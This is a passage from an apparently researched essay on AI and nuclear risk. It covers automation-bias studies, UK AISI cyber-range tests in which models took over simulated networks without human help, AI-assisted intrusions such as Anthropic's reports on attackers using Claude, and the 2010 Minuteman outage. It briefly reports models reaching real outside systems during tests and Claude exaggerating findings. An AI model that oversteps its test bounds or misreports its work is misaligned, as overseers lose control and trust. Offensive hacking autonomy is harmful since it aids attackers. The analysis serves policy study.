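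The incident supports the complexity claim more than the overload claim. A large cargo ship's manifest can have thousands of entries, so a tired analyst may well have wanted help. But no account of CNN's story says that the analyst was short of time or had too much to read. Veracity, one of the Air Force's four Vs, clearly failed here, but nobody has shown that volume was the reason.

Another case from the Iran war may be better evidence of overload. Georgia Tech (2026) describes evidence that an American cruise missile hit a girls' school next to an Iranian naval base and killed about 175 people. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school, apparently the same one. With thousands of targets to review, someone could easily leave a vital note unread. This doesn't show that AI caused the error,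 since people working from paper files have missed such notes too. Shanahan told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career field, for which he could barely find people in 2017. A shortage of trained staff would make the same amount of material harder to check, with or without AI.

Even a fairly accurate chatbot would produce many false findings of this kind because real cases are rare, which is also why most missile alarms on an ordinary day are false. If one of 10,000 ships carries nuclear components, a chatbot that catches that one but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about 100 innocent ships. It could still be useful, because 100 ships are easier to investigate than 10,000. It becomes dangerous when its flags are presented in a format that commanders associate with a completed investigation.

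### AI for three million people

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy intended to make the US military an "AI-first" force. According to the memo announcing it, everyone in the department, about three million soldiers and civilian staff, would get the best American AI models for work at every level of secrecy, The Jerusalem Post reports. The strategy covers everything from campaign planning to the final steps of an attack. Hegseth spoke of encouraging experimentation and removing bureaucratic barriers, and officials argue that the country cannot risk falling behind China.

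The Pentagon still has principles that require its AI to be traceable and its staff to exercise judgment. But according to Schuler's summary of the CNN report, organizations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026, a figure from GAO, the congressional auditor.

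With this many users, even checks that catch nearly every error will let some through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every thousand of the three million writes an AI-assisted assessment each week, and that one assessment in a thousand contains a serious error its author misses. That makes three errors a week, or 156 a year. If later reviewers catch 99% of them, one or two a year will reach someone who acts on them. If reviewers catch only 90%, about 16 will. Most would concern matters far less dangerous than a Chinese ship.

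### Who trusts the machine too much

Psychologists studied automation bias long before chatbots. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that usually alerted them to important events. When the aid missed an event, its users noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, about two thirds of its users followed it, although they could see gauges that contradicted it and had been told that the gauges were always right.

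Professional training helps less than one might hope. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also gave airline pilots in a simulator a false warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down even though other instruments showed nothing wrong, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

In the best-known experiment on a military task, published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. The participants came from nine countries with different levels of AI development. They gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent the adviser was described as being, and compared people with different amounts of knowledge and experience of AI.

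People who knew the least about AI were slightly too reluctant to take its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate how much they know. Harder tasks and a more impressive description of the AI also affected whether people switched.

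If soldiers behave like these volunteers, giving a chatbot to everyone in the Pentagon could be risky at first, because it would move many people from knowing nothing about AI to knowing a little. But the volunteers were members of the public, and nothing happened to them if they misjudged an aircraft. They might also have found the right answer by looking carefully at the picture, while an analyst can't see inside a ship.

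Evidence about military users is more limited. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed senior officers at American war colleges and found what he called a trust paradox, in which officers may support adopting AI-enabled weapons that they do not fully trust. The survey measured attitudes, not how often officers check AI output. Officers who report distrust may still fail to check it during a busy night shift.

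Medical researchers have tested experts more directly. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 46% of the time.

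Georgia Tech argues that automation bias in military targeting is an old concern and cites the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. This is a poor example of trusting a machine too much. A Navy investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew misread correct data because they expected an attack. Petrov's doubts about his computer in 1983 turned out to be right, but an officer who distrusts every machine will sometimes make the same mistake as the cruiser's crew.

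### Slovic and Lin's argument

In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war even when the information reaching leaders is correct. They say it could do so just by increasing the speed and volume of that information, without launching anything or even recommending a strike, because leaders' judgment about mass death is already poor.

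One weakness they describe is psychic numbing. People recognize danger partly through emotion, but their feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Another is that an immediate goal, such as saving troops, can crowd out larger but harder-to-imagine consequences, such as ruined harvests and famine after a nuclear war. In *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, Quist summarizes an earlier paper in which Slovic and Lin called this second weakness the prominence effect and worried mainly about social media. The newer article applies the same psychology to AI instead.

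*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans. Participants imagined a ground war against Iran that the United States could win. They could continue the war, or end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city, without losing any more American troops. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it. In a separate group, for whom it would kill 2 million, 27.6% did, so twenty times as many deaths lowered support by four percentage points.

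Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one of the two rose to 40%, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. Slovic and Lin connect this to a Pentagon review meant to give the president more nuclear options in a crisis.

The experiments are good evidence that accurate casualty figures do not guarantee sensible decisions, but much weaker evidence about AI, which played no part in them. Participants were not overloaded with information or short of time, and they chose a deliberate strike in a war they were winning, which is quite different from starting a war by accident. To connect the experiments to AI, Slovic and Lin describe a hypothetical exercise in which an AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move and a worried official suspects preparations for an attack. This could happen, but it could also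 happen with a satellite photograph and no AI, so Slovic and Lin need a reason to think that AI makes the official's error more likely.

The best candidate is the effect of comparison. Software can produce a longer list of military options than a tired planning staff, and adding an option changed people's choices in the experiment. But placing the two strikes side by side nearly eliminated support for the worse one, so a possible remedy is for planning tools to always show the expected deaths from every option, including waiting.

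### Could AI reduce the overload?

Software that sorts information might give leaders less to read and more time to think. It can group a thousand copies of one rumor, translate intercepts, and show that two apparently separate reports came from the same source. In the ship case, a second program could have compared the claim about nuclear components with the manifest and requested the entry that supported it. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) also describes a possible role for AI in early warning that helps prevent escalation. But it identifies a serious difficulty: crisis data look different from the peacetime data on which developers train and test a system. A filter might therefore work well for years and then fail in a crisis.

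Medicine again offers the clearest evidence that filtering can work. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Kristina Lång and colleagues found in 2023 that AI support cut radiologists' screen-reading work by 44% without reducing the number of cancers detected. The AI decided which scans needed two readers and highlighted suspicious areas. This is compatible with Dratsch's result, because the system was accurate enough that its benefits outweighed whatever automation bias it caused. Radiologists also eventually learn who had cancer, whereas intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right, and there is no large set of real nuclear attacks on which to test a warning system.

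The effect of AI summaries depends largely on how organizations use the time saved. An analyst with eight hours and 40 reports has 12 minutes for each. If AI summaries cut that to three minutes, the analyst has six hours left to check the most important claims. But a manager might instead assign 160 reports, which would leave no time for checking. If one summary in a hundred contains a serious error, the analyst would then encounter an average of 1.6 such errors a day instead of 0.4. The first case supports the optimists and the second supports Slovic and Lin, even though the software is the same.

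An experiment could give working analysts realistic crisis traffic, with and without AI, at normal and very high volumes, with some false reports and true warnings planted among the routine material. Researchers would count both the false reports analysts passed on and the true warnings they missed, since a filter can reduce one by increasing the other. Some of the AI's summaries would have to be wrong. Another group could use the AI but have to open the original source before sending anything, a step apparently skipped in the ship case.

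Such a study could be fairly small. If analysts passed on 5% of planted falsehoods without AI and 10% with it, researchers would need about 430 judgments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each analyst judged 20 falsehoods, that would take 22 analysts per group, though the study would need more than that because one person's judgments tend to be similar. The Pentagon has enough analysts and old intelligence traffic to run the study, and could repeat it whenever it adopts a new model.

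## AI hacking tools and who can use them

A hoaxer can frighten a president with a phone call, but planting false data in a government network requires hacking into it. In 2021, James Johnson thought less sophisticated groups could not attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, but AI has since made hacking in general much cheaper. In a test published in December 2026, a model took over a fairly well-protected simulated company network at a typical cost of $168. The testers had turned off the model's safeguards, however, and the public cannot buy that version.

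### From half an attack to a hardened network

The most useful series of measurements comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

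Early in 2026, the best models completed about half the steps. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, averaged 16, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version did so twice as often and also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems.

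Both networks were easy targets. AISI had planted weaknesses in them, nobody defended them, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The models also had access to the network at the start of each attack.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, reviewed its design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models still solved it in every run they completed. The table also includes two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Their results, and the cost for Opus 4.6, come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A blank means AISI gave no cost.

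| Published in 2026 | Model | Range | Result | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Averaged 16 of 32 steps | About $85 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 runs | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 | |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 | |
| May | Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 | |
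| July | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | The Last Ones | Stalled after about step 11 | About $46 |
| July | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | The Last Ones | Got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model | About $1.19 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished | |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 11 of 11 | $429 (median) |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 12 of 12 | $168 (median) |

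GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, leads with the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months of human work, which some coverage contrasted with those five hours, went into building the test rather than passing it.

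Some conditions favored the models. A configuration mistake let them reach protected internal systems from the start without login details. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond, that AISI had turned off one built-in Windows defense for technical reasons, and that the software lacked the latest patches. Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access and no human to steer them, and the network had no employees to deceive. AISI describes its results as a lower bound on the models' abilities.

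With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is still very high, but it applies to one network. Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, so the difficulty labels are evidently rough. GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite."

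Money is no longer much of an obstacle for someone with full access to such a model, since a median run costs about as much as an hour or two of a consultant's time. Skill also matters less, because AISI gave the models only an objective and left the planning to them. But AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and a beginner using one might choose the wrong target, misread the model's findings or get caught.

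### Who has used AI to break in

In the best-known case, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it attributed to the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

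Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to verify its account. If the account is accurate, AI mainly reduced the amount of work this group had to do. The operators had built their own software to direct Claude, which beginners could not have done, and a government can usually hire more hackers.

In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, apparently doing the work of a team alone. The extortionist sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Another user, based in Britain, sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 a copy but seemed unable to write its harder parts without AI.

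In February 2026, Amazon's security staff reported a clearer case of an attacker with limited skills. A Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. When a network was well protected, the attackers generally gave up and looked for an easier one. AI let them break into many more networks, but mostly ones that a competent hacker could already have broken into.

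In late November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were combining software intended for security testing with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one such program to breach the European Commission. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thought the tools gave them no more capability than a typical attacker has. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals much.

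According to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, British officials had said earlier that month that they had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found. Both statements can be true, because some attackers may have used AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. That would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without adding much to the total.

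Hostile states still carried out three quarters of the attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure over a year, according to the NCSC's chief executive in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The count includes attacks on hospitals, electricity, water and finance, and doesn't show how many used AI.

The figure also suggests how an outsider could cause trouble without getting near a nuclear system. If most serious intrusions come from states, officials who find a new one during a crisis have good reason to suspect the rival state, and they will usually be right. But if criminals and governments now use the same AI models and free software, their attacks may look more alike, making it harder to recognize the quarter that states did not carry out. Officials could then mistake a gang that wanted only a ransom for a hostile military. There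 is no publicly known case of this happening between nuclear powers.

Some intrusions have had no human attacker. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests in the summer of 2026.

### How long access limits last

A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and decide who gets access to the model. Anthropic at first gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards and reserves a less restricted version for security professionals it vets and monitors, according to Thesis9.

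OpenAI took these precautions because it rates the model's hacking ability as "Critical." It gives this rating to models that can either devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating.

Account bans are a weaker barrier. Anthropic banned the Chinese group's accounts only after the group had broken into several organizations. A banned user can open another account under a false name, buy access from a reseller or switch to an open-weight model.

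Restrictions on who can use AI hacking tools will work only until open-weight models have similar abilities. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it cannot monitor users or take the model back, and users can often train the safeguards out. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Developers would struggle to leave hacking skills out of their models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which customers want.

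The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in hacking ability (*Open-weight models*). In July, AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures do not show whether the lag has grown since July.

Epoch AI's estimate implies that an open-weight model would match the abilities Mythos Preview had in April 2026 in October or November of that year. One would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, in May or June 2027. These dates could easily be wrong. AISI warned that its own estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

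A model's hacking ability also depends on the software around it. The consulting firm Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap added software then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. If that result holds up elsewhere, restricting the best model would delay attackers less than a comparison of models without such software suggests.

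*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that advances in open models had made it pointless to debate restricting Mythos. This seems too strong. A half-year delay is long enough to fix many flaws, and an attacker who has to wait may miss the crisis they hoped to exploit. But the limits hold back a gang or a militant group much more than a large state such as China, which has its own AI companies and does not need an American company's permission.

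### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models, usually with better access to their own software and several months' head start. Each flaw they fix is also removed for every attacker. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI engineers used frontier models to look for mistakes in the setup of their own research platform.

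Software companies are doing this on a much larger scale. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. In September, Martin reported record numbers of patches and no comparable rise in attacks. This is evidence for the optimists, although two months later the NCSC noticed its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks.

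However, a patch only protects users who install it, and publishing one can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. In such cases, attackers and defenders race over days or weeks, so a six-month lead in models doesn't help defenders much.

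Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders for now because they can use it more freely. He cites a saying among security researchers that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker can run an experimental program on a network without caring whether half the machines crash. A hospital's security team has to persuade its managers that a patch will not interrupt treatment, and then find a night to install it.

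Fixing most of the flaws may not be enough. Suppose a network has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one. If the owners fix 95, the attacker still has a 67% chance of finding at least one of the remaining five. If they fix 99, the chance falls to 20%. The example exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because one flaw rarely gives control of a whole network, but it shows why the last few repairs matter.

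Old equipment often goes unpatched, as its manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches or gone out of business. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) attributes British organizations' exposure to "tech on the cheap". According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency expects attackers to use AI against known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

Military systems are also slow to be patched, but for a better reason. Engineers who maintain a warning radar or a launch network should be reluctant to change software that works, because a bad update could cause a false alarm or block a genuine order. If they need two years to test and install a fix, an open-weight model will probably match today's best models long before they finish. AI could speed up the testing, but somebody still has to accept responsibility for the change. However, very old or unusual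 equipment may be hard for a model to attack because little about it is public.

### Isolated military networks

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models tested on it started with a connection to the network. An attacker would first need an insider, a compromised supplier or some other way in to reach a military network with no link to the internet, and Zero Energy did not test any of these. AISI plans to test attacks from outside separately from attacks by an intruder who already has access.

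Isolated computer systems can still be attacked. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an isolated Iranian enrichment plant around 2010. The operation took years of preparation and detailed knowledge of the equipment. An AI model might shorten the programming considerably, but it could not easily obtain a copy of a classified warning system to practice on. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against ordinary Windows systems is weak evidence that it could break into custom military hardware.

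Cheap attempts are also less useful against a network with people actively defending it, which Zero Energy did not have. At the median cost of $168 per run, $10,000 pays for 59 runs. If each had an independent 2% chance of success against a better-defended network, the chance of at least one success would be about 70%. But the first few failures would probably alert the defenders, who could then disconnect machines, change passwords and look for the source.

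Even complete control of a military network would not be enough to fake an attack. The models on Zero Energy had to gain administrative control of the research systems, a technical goal that a program can check. An intruder simulating a missile attack would also have to produce false data that convinced experienced officers and matched sensors on other networks. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognized false data partly because the satellites and radars showed no attack.

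An intruder could do damage without any of that. Many ordinary networks support NC3, and some of them resemble Zero Energy more than they resemble an isolated launch system. Officials could mistake a break-in on one of these networks for an attempt to disable their nuclear forces, which is the error that worries Cortino and Murphy. Tests on a cyber range cannot measure that risk, because no officials have to decide what a break-in means.

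## The loss of contact with fifty US missiles in 2010

Shortly before two in the morning on October 23, 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based force. The outage lasted about 45 minutes. A loose circuit card had caused it, but nobody knew that at the time. President Obama later ordered an inquiry into whether a hacker could break into the arsenal.

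### What went wrong

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centers, connected by buried cables. Each center normally monitors ten missiles. The centers take turns requesting status reports from the missiles, but that night one center "didn't wait to take its turn," an Air Force spokesman told Cronk (*No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*, 2010). Air & Space Forces Magazine compares the result to 50 people trying to talk at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency.

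The crews isolated the problem and moved control of all 50 missiles to a single center. Security teams then spent several hours visiting every silo to make sure nobody had broken in. An officer woke a colonel to report the incident and began by saying that "nothing has inadvertently launched and nobody is dead," according to transcripts quoted in VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*.

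A maintenance worker had installed the card about ten hours earlier. It was an eighth of an inch short of fully seated, according to the Associated Press's *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world* (VICE News says a sixteenth). The same fault had occurred in 1998, and investigators had recommended laying a straightedge across the cards after replacing one. The 2010 investigators thought this might have prevented the outage completely, but the Air Force had never implemented some of the 1998 recommendations. Scott Sagan's complaint that officials learn too little from such accidents seems fair.

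### Could anyone have fired the missiles, or stopped them?

Officials said that the missiles could not have launched by accident and that the squadron could still have fought a war. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reports that a flying command post could have fired the missiles, and that nobody activated it because the country was not on high alert. But former missile officer John Noonan, who had seen crews lose contact with a single missile three or four times in 300 shifts, called losing contact with 50 "a big deal," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

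Blair was more worried about an unauthorized launch. Crews can normally detect an attempt and cancel it, but during the blackout they could do neither. In Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, he admitted that this was a remote, worst-case scenario and that the Pentagon dismissed it.

An unauthorized launch during the accidental blackout was unlikely, because someone would have had to attempt it in the same 45 minutes that a circuit card happened to be loose. A hacker who could cause a blackout could time it to match a launch attempt, but would still need valid launch codes.

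The incident did not come close to causing nuclear war. The warning system showed no attack, and the crews fixed the problem with a backup designed for such failures. In a severe crisis, however, a commander who suddenly lost contact with 50 missiles might have suspected that an enemy attack had begun, and inspecting the silos took hours.

### The hacker inquiry

Investigators finished their 88-page report, code-named Red Domino, in December 2011. It is still classified, and two people well placed to know its contents disagree about them.

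Blair wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a New York Times opinion article, that the investigators had found deficiencies. Citing officials involved in the inquiry, he wrote that internet connections at the silos could have let hackers disable the missiles for days or weeks. But Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean."

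*Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (Unal and Lewis, 2018), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, describes the same weakness in the silos. It cites Blair's article for this, so it is not a separate source.

Blair and Morris may disagree about what counts as a serious flaw. The alleged flaw would have stopped the missiles from flying, which is a problem for deterrence but does not let anyone launch them. VICE News reported in 2017 that the missile system had no direct connection to the internet. The Air Force may have removed a connection by then, or Blair's sources may have meant an indirect one.

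### What a hacker could do to a nuclear force

The table lists four kinds of interference, roughly from hardest to easiest, and the closest publicly recorded event for each. None of these events involved a known attack.

| Interference | Main obstacle | Nearest known event |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a launch order | Crews need valid codes from outside their own launch center | A weakness in a naval radio network, found in the 1990s |
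| Faking an attack in the warning system | Independent sensors would have to show the same attack | The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 |
| Delaying or blocking orders | Orders can travel by several telephone, satellite and radio networks | The Wyoming outage of 2010 |
| Making a state doubt its own forces | The state must show that nobody has tampered with them | The same outage, before crews found the cause |

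*Nuclear Weapons in the New Cyber Age* (Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer, 2018), a report for NTI, calls an illicit launch order sent through a compromised command system "perhaps less credible" than other routes to unauthorized use. An expert interviewed by NTI thought we must assume that a hacker could launch a missile, but considered this "very, very unlikely." The order of the other rows is a judgment based on how many safeguards an attacker would have to defeat.

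The naval case shows why forging a launch order is hard but still a reasonable concern. According to Blair, Pentagon investigators found that outsiders might have been able to take over a transmitter that sends launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected order unless a second source confirmed it. This safeguard works even if engineers have missed another flaw in the radio network.

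Faking an attack is probably easier than forging an order, because the attacker needs no launch codes and leaves the decision to the president. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer consider a convincing false warning especially dangerous because of the pressure to launch on warning. Unal and Lewis distinguish altering real data from spoofing, which means creating false data that seem to come from a legitimate source.

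An attacker can delay some messages by disrupting one network, but would have to disrupt every network at about the same time to cut off a president's communications. The land-based missiles also have a backup for the loss of launch centers. Borja (2020) explains in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, a study of the missile force, that any center can take over the whole squadron, which is how the crews recovered in 2010.

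#### Why doubt is easier to create

Suppose technicians find malicious software on a network that handles maintenance records for missiles. It may be there only to steal the records, or it may be part of a larger intrusion that also reached the missiles. Even if the intruder has done nothing to the weapons and doesn't know how they work, the government now has to establish that they are sound. Unal and Lewis point out that a successful intrusion can go unnoticed for years. An intruder interested only in conventional forces could cause the same alarm if nuclear and conventional forces share the network.

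North Korea may already have this problem. The United States reportedly interfered with its missile program, causing tests to fail. When a missile explodes, North Korean engineers must therefore consider sabotage as well as manufacturing faults such as a bad weld. The report could make them suspicious even if it was false.

It is less clear how a government would act on such doubts. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer think that finding software capable of disabling nuclear forces during a conflict could make nuclear use more likely. This makes sense if leaders think they are about to lose weapons that still work. But leaders who think the weapons have already failed have little to gain by ordering a launch, and good reason to wait while engineers investigate.

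Unal and Lewis describe how secretly disabling some of a rival's missiles can be dangerous even if the rival never finds out. The attacker feels safe enough to take risks, and the rival feels safe too because it thinks its missiles work. The attacker cannot correct that belief without revealing the sabotage, and the rival would then repair the missiles. Researchers have since used war games to study how players behave with such a weapon.

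### Isolation, suppliers and old computers

Isolation from the internet keeps out most hackers, but workers still need access to the equipment to repair it. An authorized worker on a routine job brought in the card that cut off the Wyoming missiles. Unal and Lewis make the same point about missile submarines, which are cut off from outside networks when submerged but come into port for maintenance.

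Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer warn that malicious software could also enter a component during manufacture, much of which takes place outside secure factories. Governments often can't avoid this risk by buying parts made at home. According to Unal and Lewis, investigators found components from Britain, the United States and South Korea in the debris of a North Korean rocket launched in 2012. An attacker who tampers with parts must still know where they will end up, or accept that most of them will go into something harmless.

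The age of the American equipment has given it some protection. In 2013, General Robert Kehler, then head of Strategic Command, said that older nuclear systems were less vulnerable to attacks through computer networks, but he was still "very concerned" about them (Fox News' *Official worried about cyber attacks on US nuclear command and control*). Some launch centers were still using eight-inch floppy disks in 2017. The cyber-nuclear specialist Andrew Futter told VICE News that an old system is not necessarily a bad one. Futter also worried that officers would not understand its replacement well enough to recognize a false report.

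But the old equipment will eventually have to be replaced. GAO found in 2016 that one command system cost about $75 million a year to maintain, largely because replacement parts were obsolete and hard to find. Old equipment can also cause accidents, as the outage began in one of these old computers. New equipment can become outdated quickly too. The Royal Navy put a version of Windows XP on its missile submarines in 2008, and Microsoft stopped issuing security updates for it six years later.

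The military has to decide how much its new nuclear systems should do. The chair of an Air Force advisory board said in 2016 that future nuclear weapons systems would be "network-connected." A few months later, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, recommended against networking new nuclear capabilities by default. Herbert Lin's 2021 book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* argues that the military should ask for fewer functions, because each one makes a system more complex and therefore harder to secure. Borja adds that errors are cheapest to fix during design. Once the missiles are in their silos, each repair may take some of them out of service.

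Some measures that would make the missiles safer would also make them slower to fire. Borja's example is the physical locks that crews use to prevent a launch during maintenance. Using them every day would stop a hacker from launching a missile, but somebody would have to visit each silo before the president could use the weapons. This is another case of the "always/never" conflict, which better software will not remove.

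### What the reviews found

The official reviews are more worrying than the Air Force's public statements, but they say less about nuclear weapons than people often assume.

In January 2013, more than two years after the Wyoming outage, the Defense Science Board concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated opponent with ample resources. According to Borja, the Board also revealed that nobody had yet carried out a full cyber inspection of the nuclear arsenal beyond the land-based missiles.

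Kehler answered in March, in testimony printed in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization*. He did not believe that any critical vulnerability would "disconnect the President from the forces," and mentioned a recently completed review of the Minuteman system. But he agreed that the military needed to rehearse such attacks better. General Keith Alexander, who ran Cyber Command, added that the military relied on civilian power and communications networks, and that switching to backups would complicate its work considerably.

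GAO's 2018 audit reported that between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development. Using fairly simple tools, they took control of systems and largely went unnoticed. Borja reports that GAO staff confirmed the audit had included nuclear systems. But GAO did not say which weapons had which flaws, so the audit does not show that a tester ever took control of a nuclear weapon. Because the systems were still in development, the military also had a chance to fix them.

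The outside experts mostly agree that the risk is real and that nobody can measure it. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) states that "nuclear weapons can be hacked." Four years earlier, Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer had written more cautiously for NTI that no one could assume digital nuclear systems were free of intruders, and that no cyberattack on a nuclear weapons system had ever become public.

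### A bet on unknown flaws

In May 2026, the nuclear scholar Thomas Fraise raised the question again in response to Claude Mythos Preview's results in hacking tests. Fraise argued that nuclear deterrence is a bet that there are no serious flaws, which nobody can prove.

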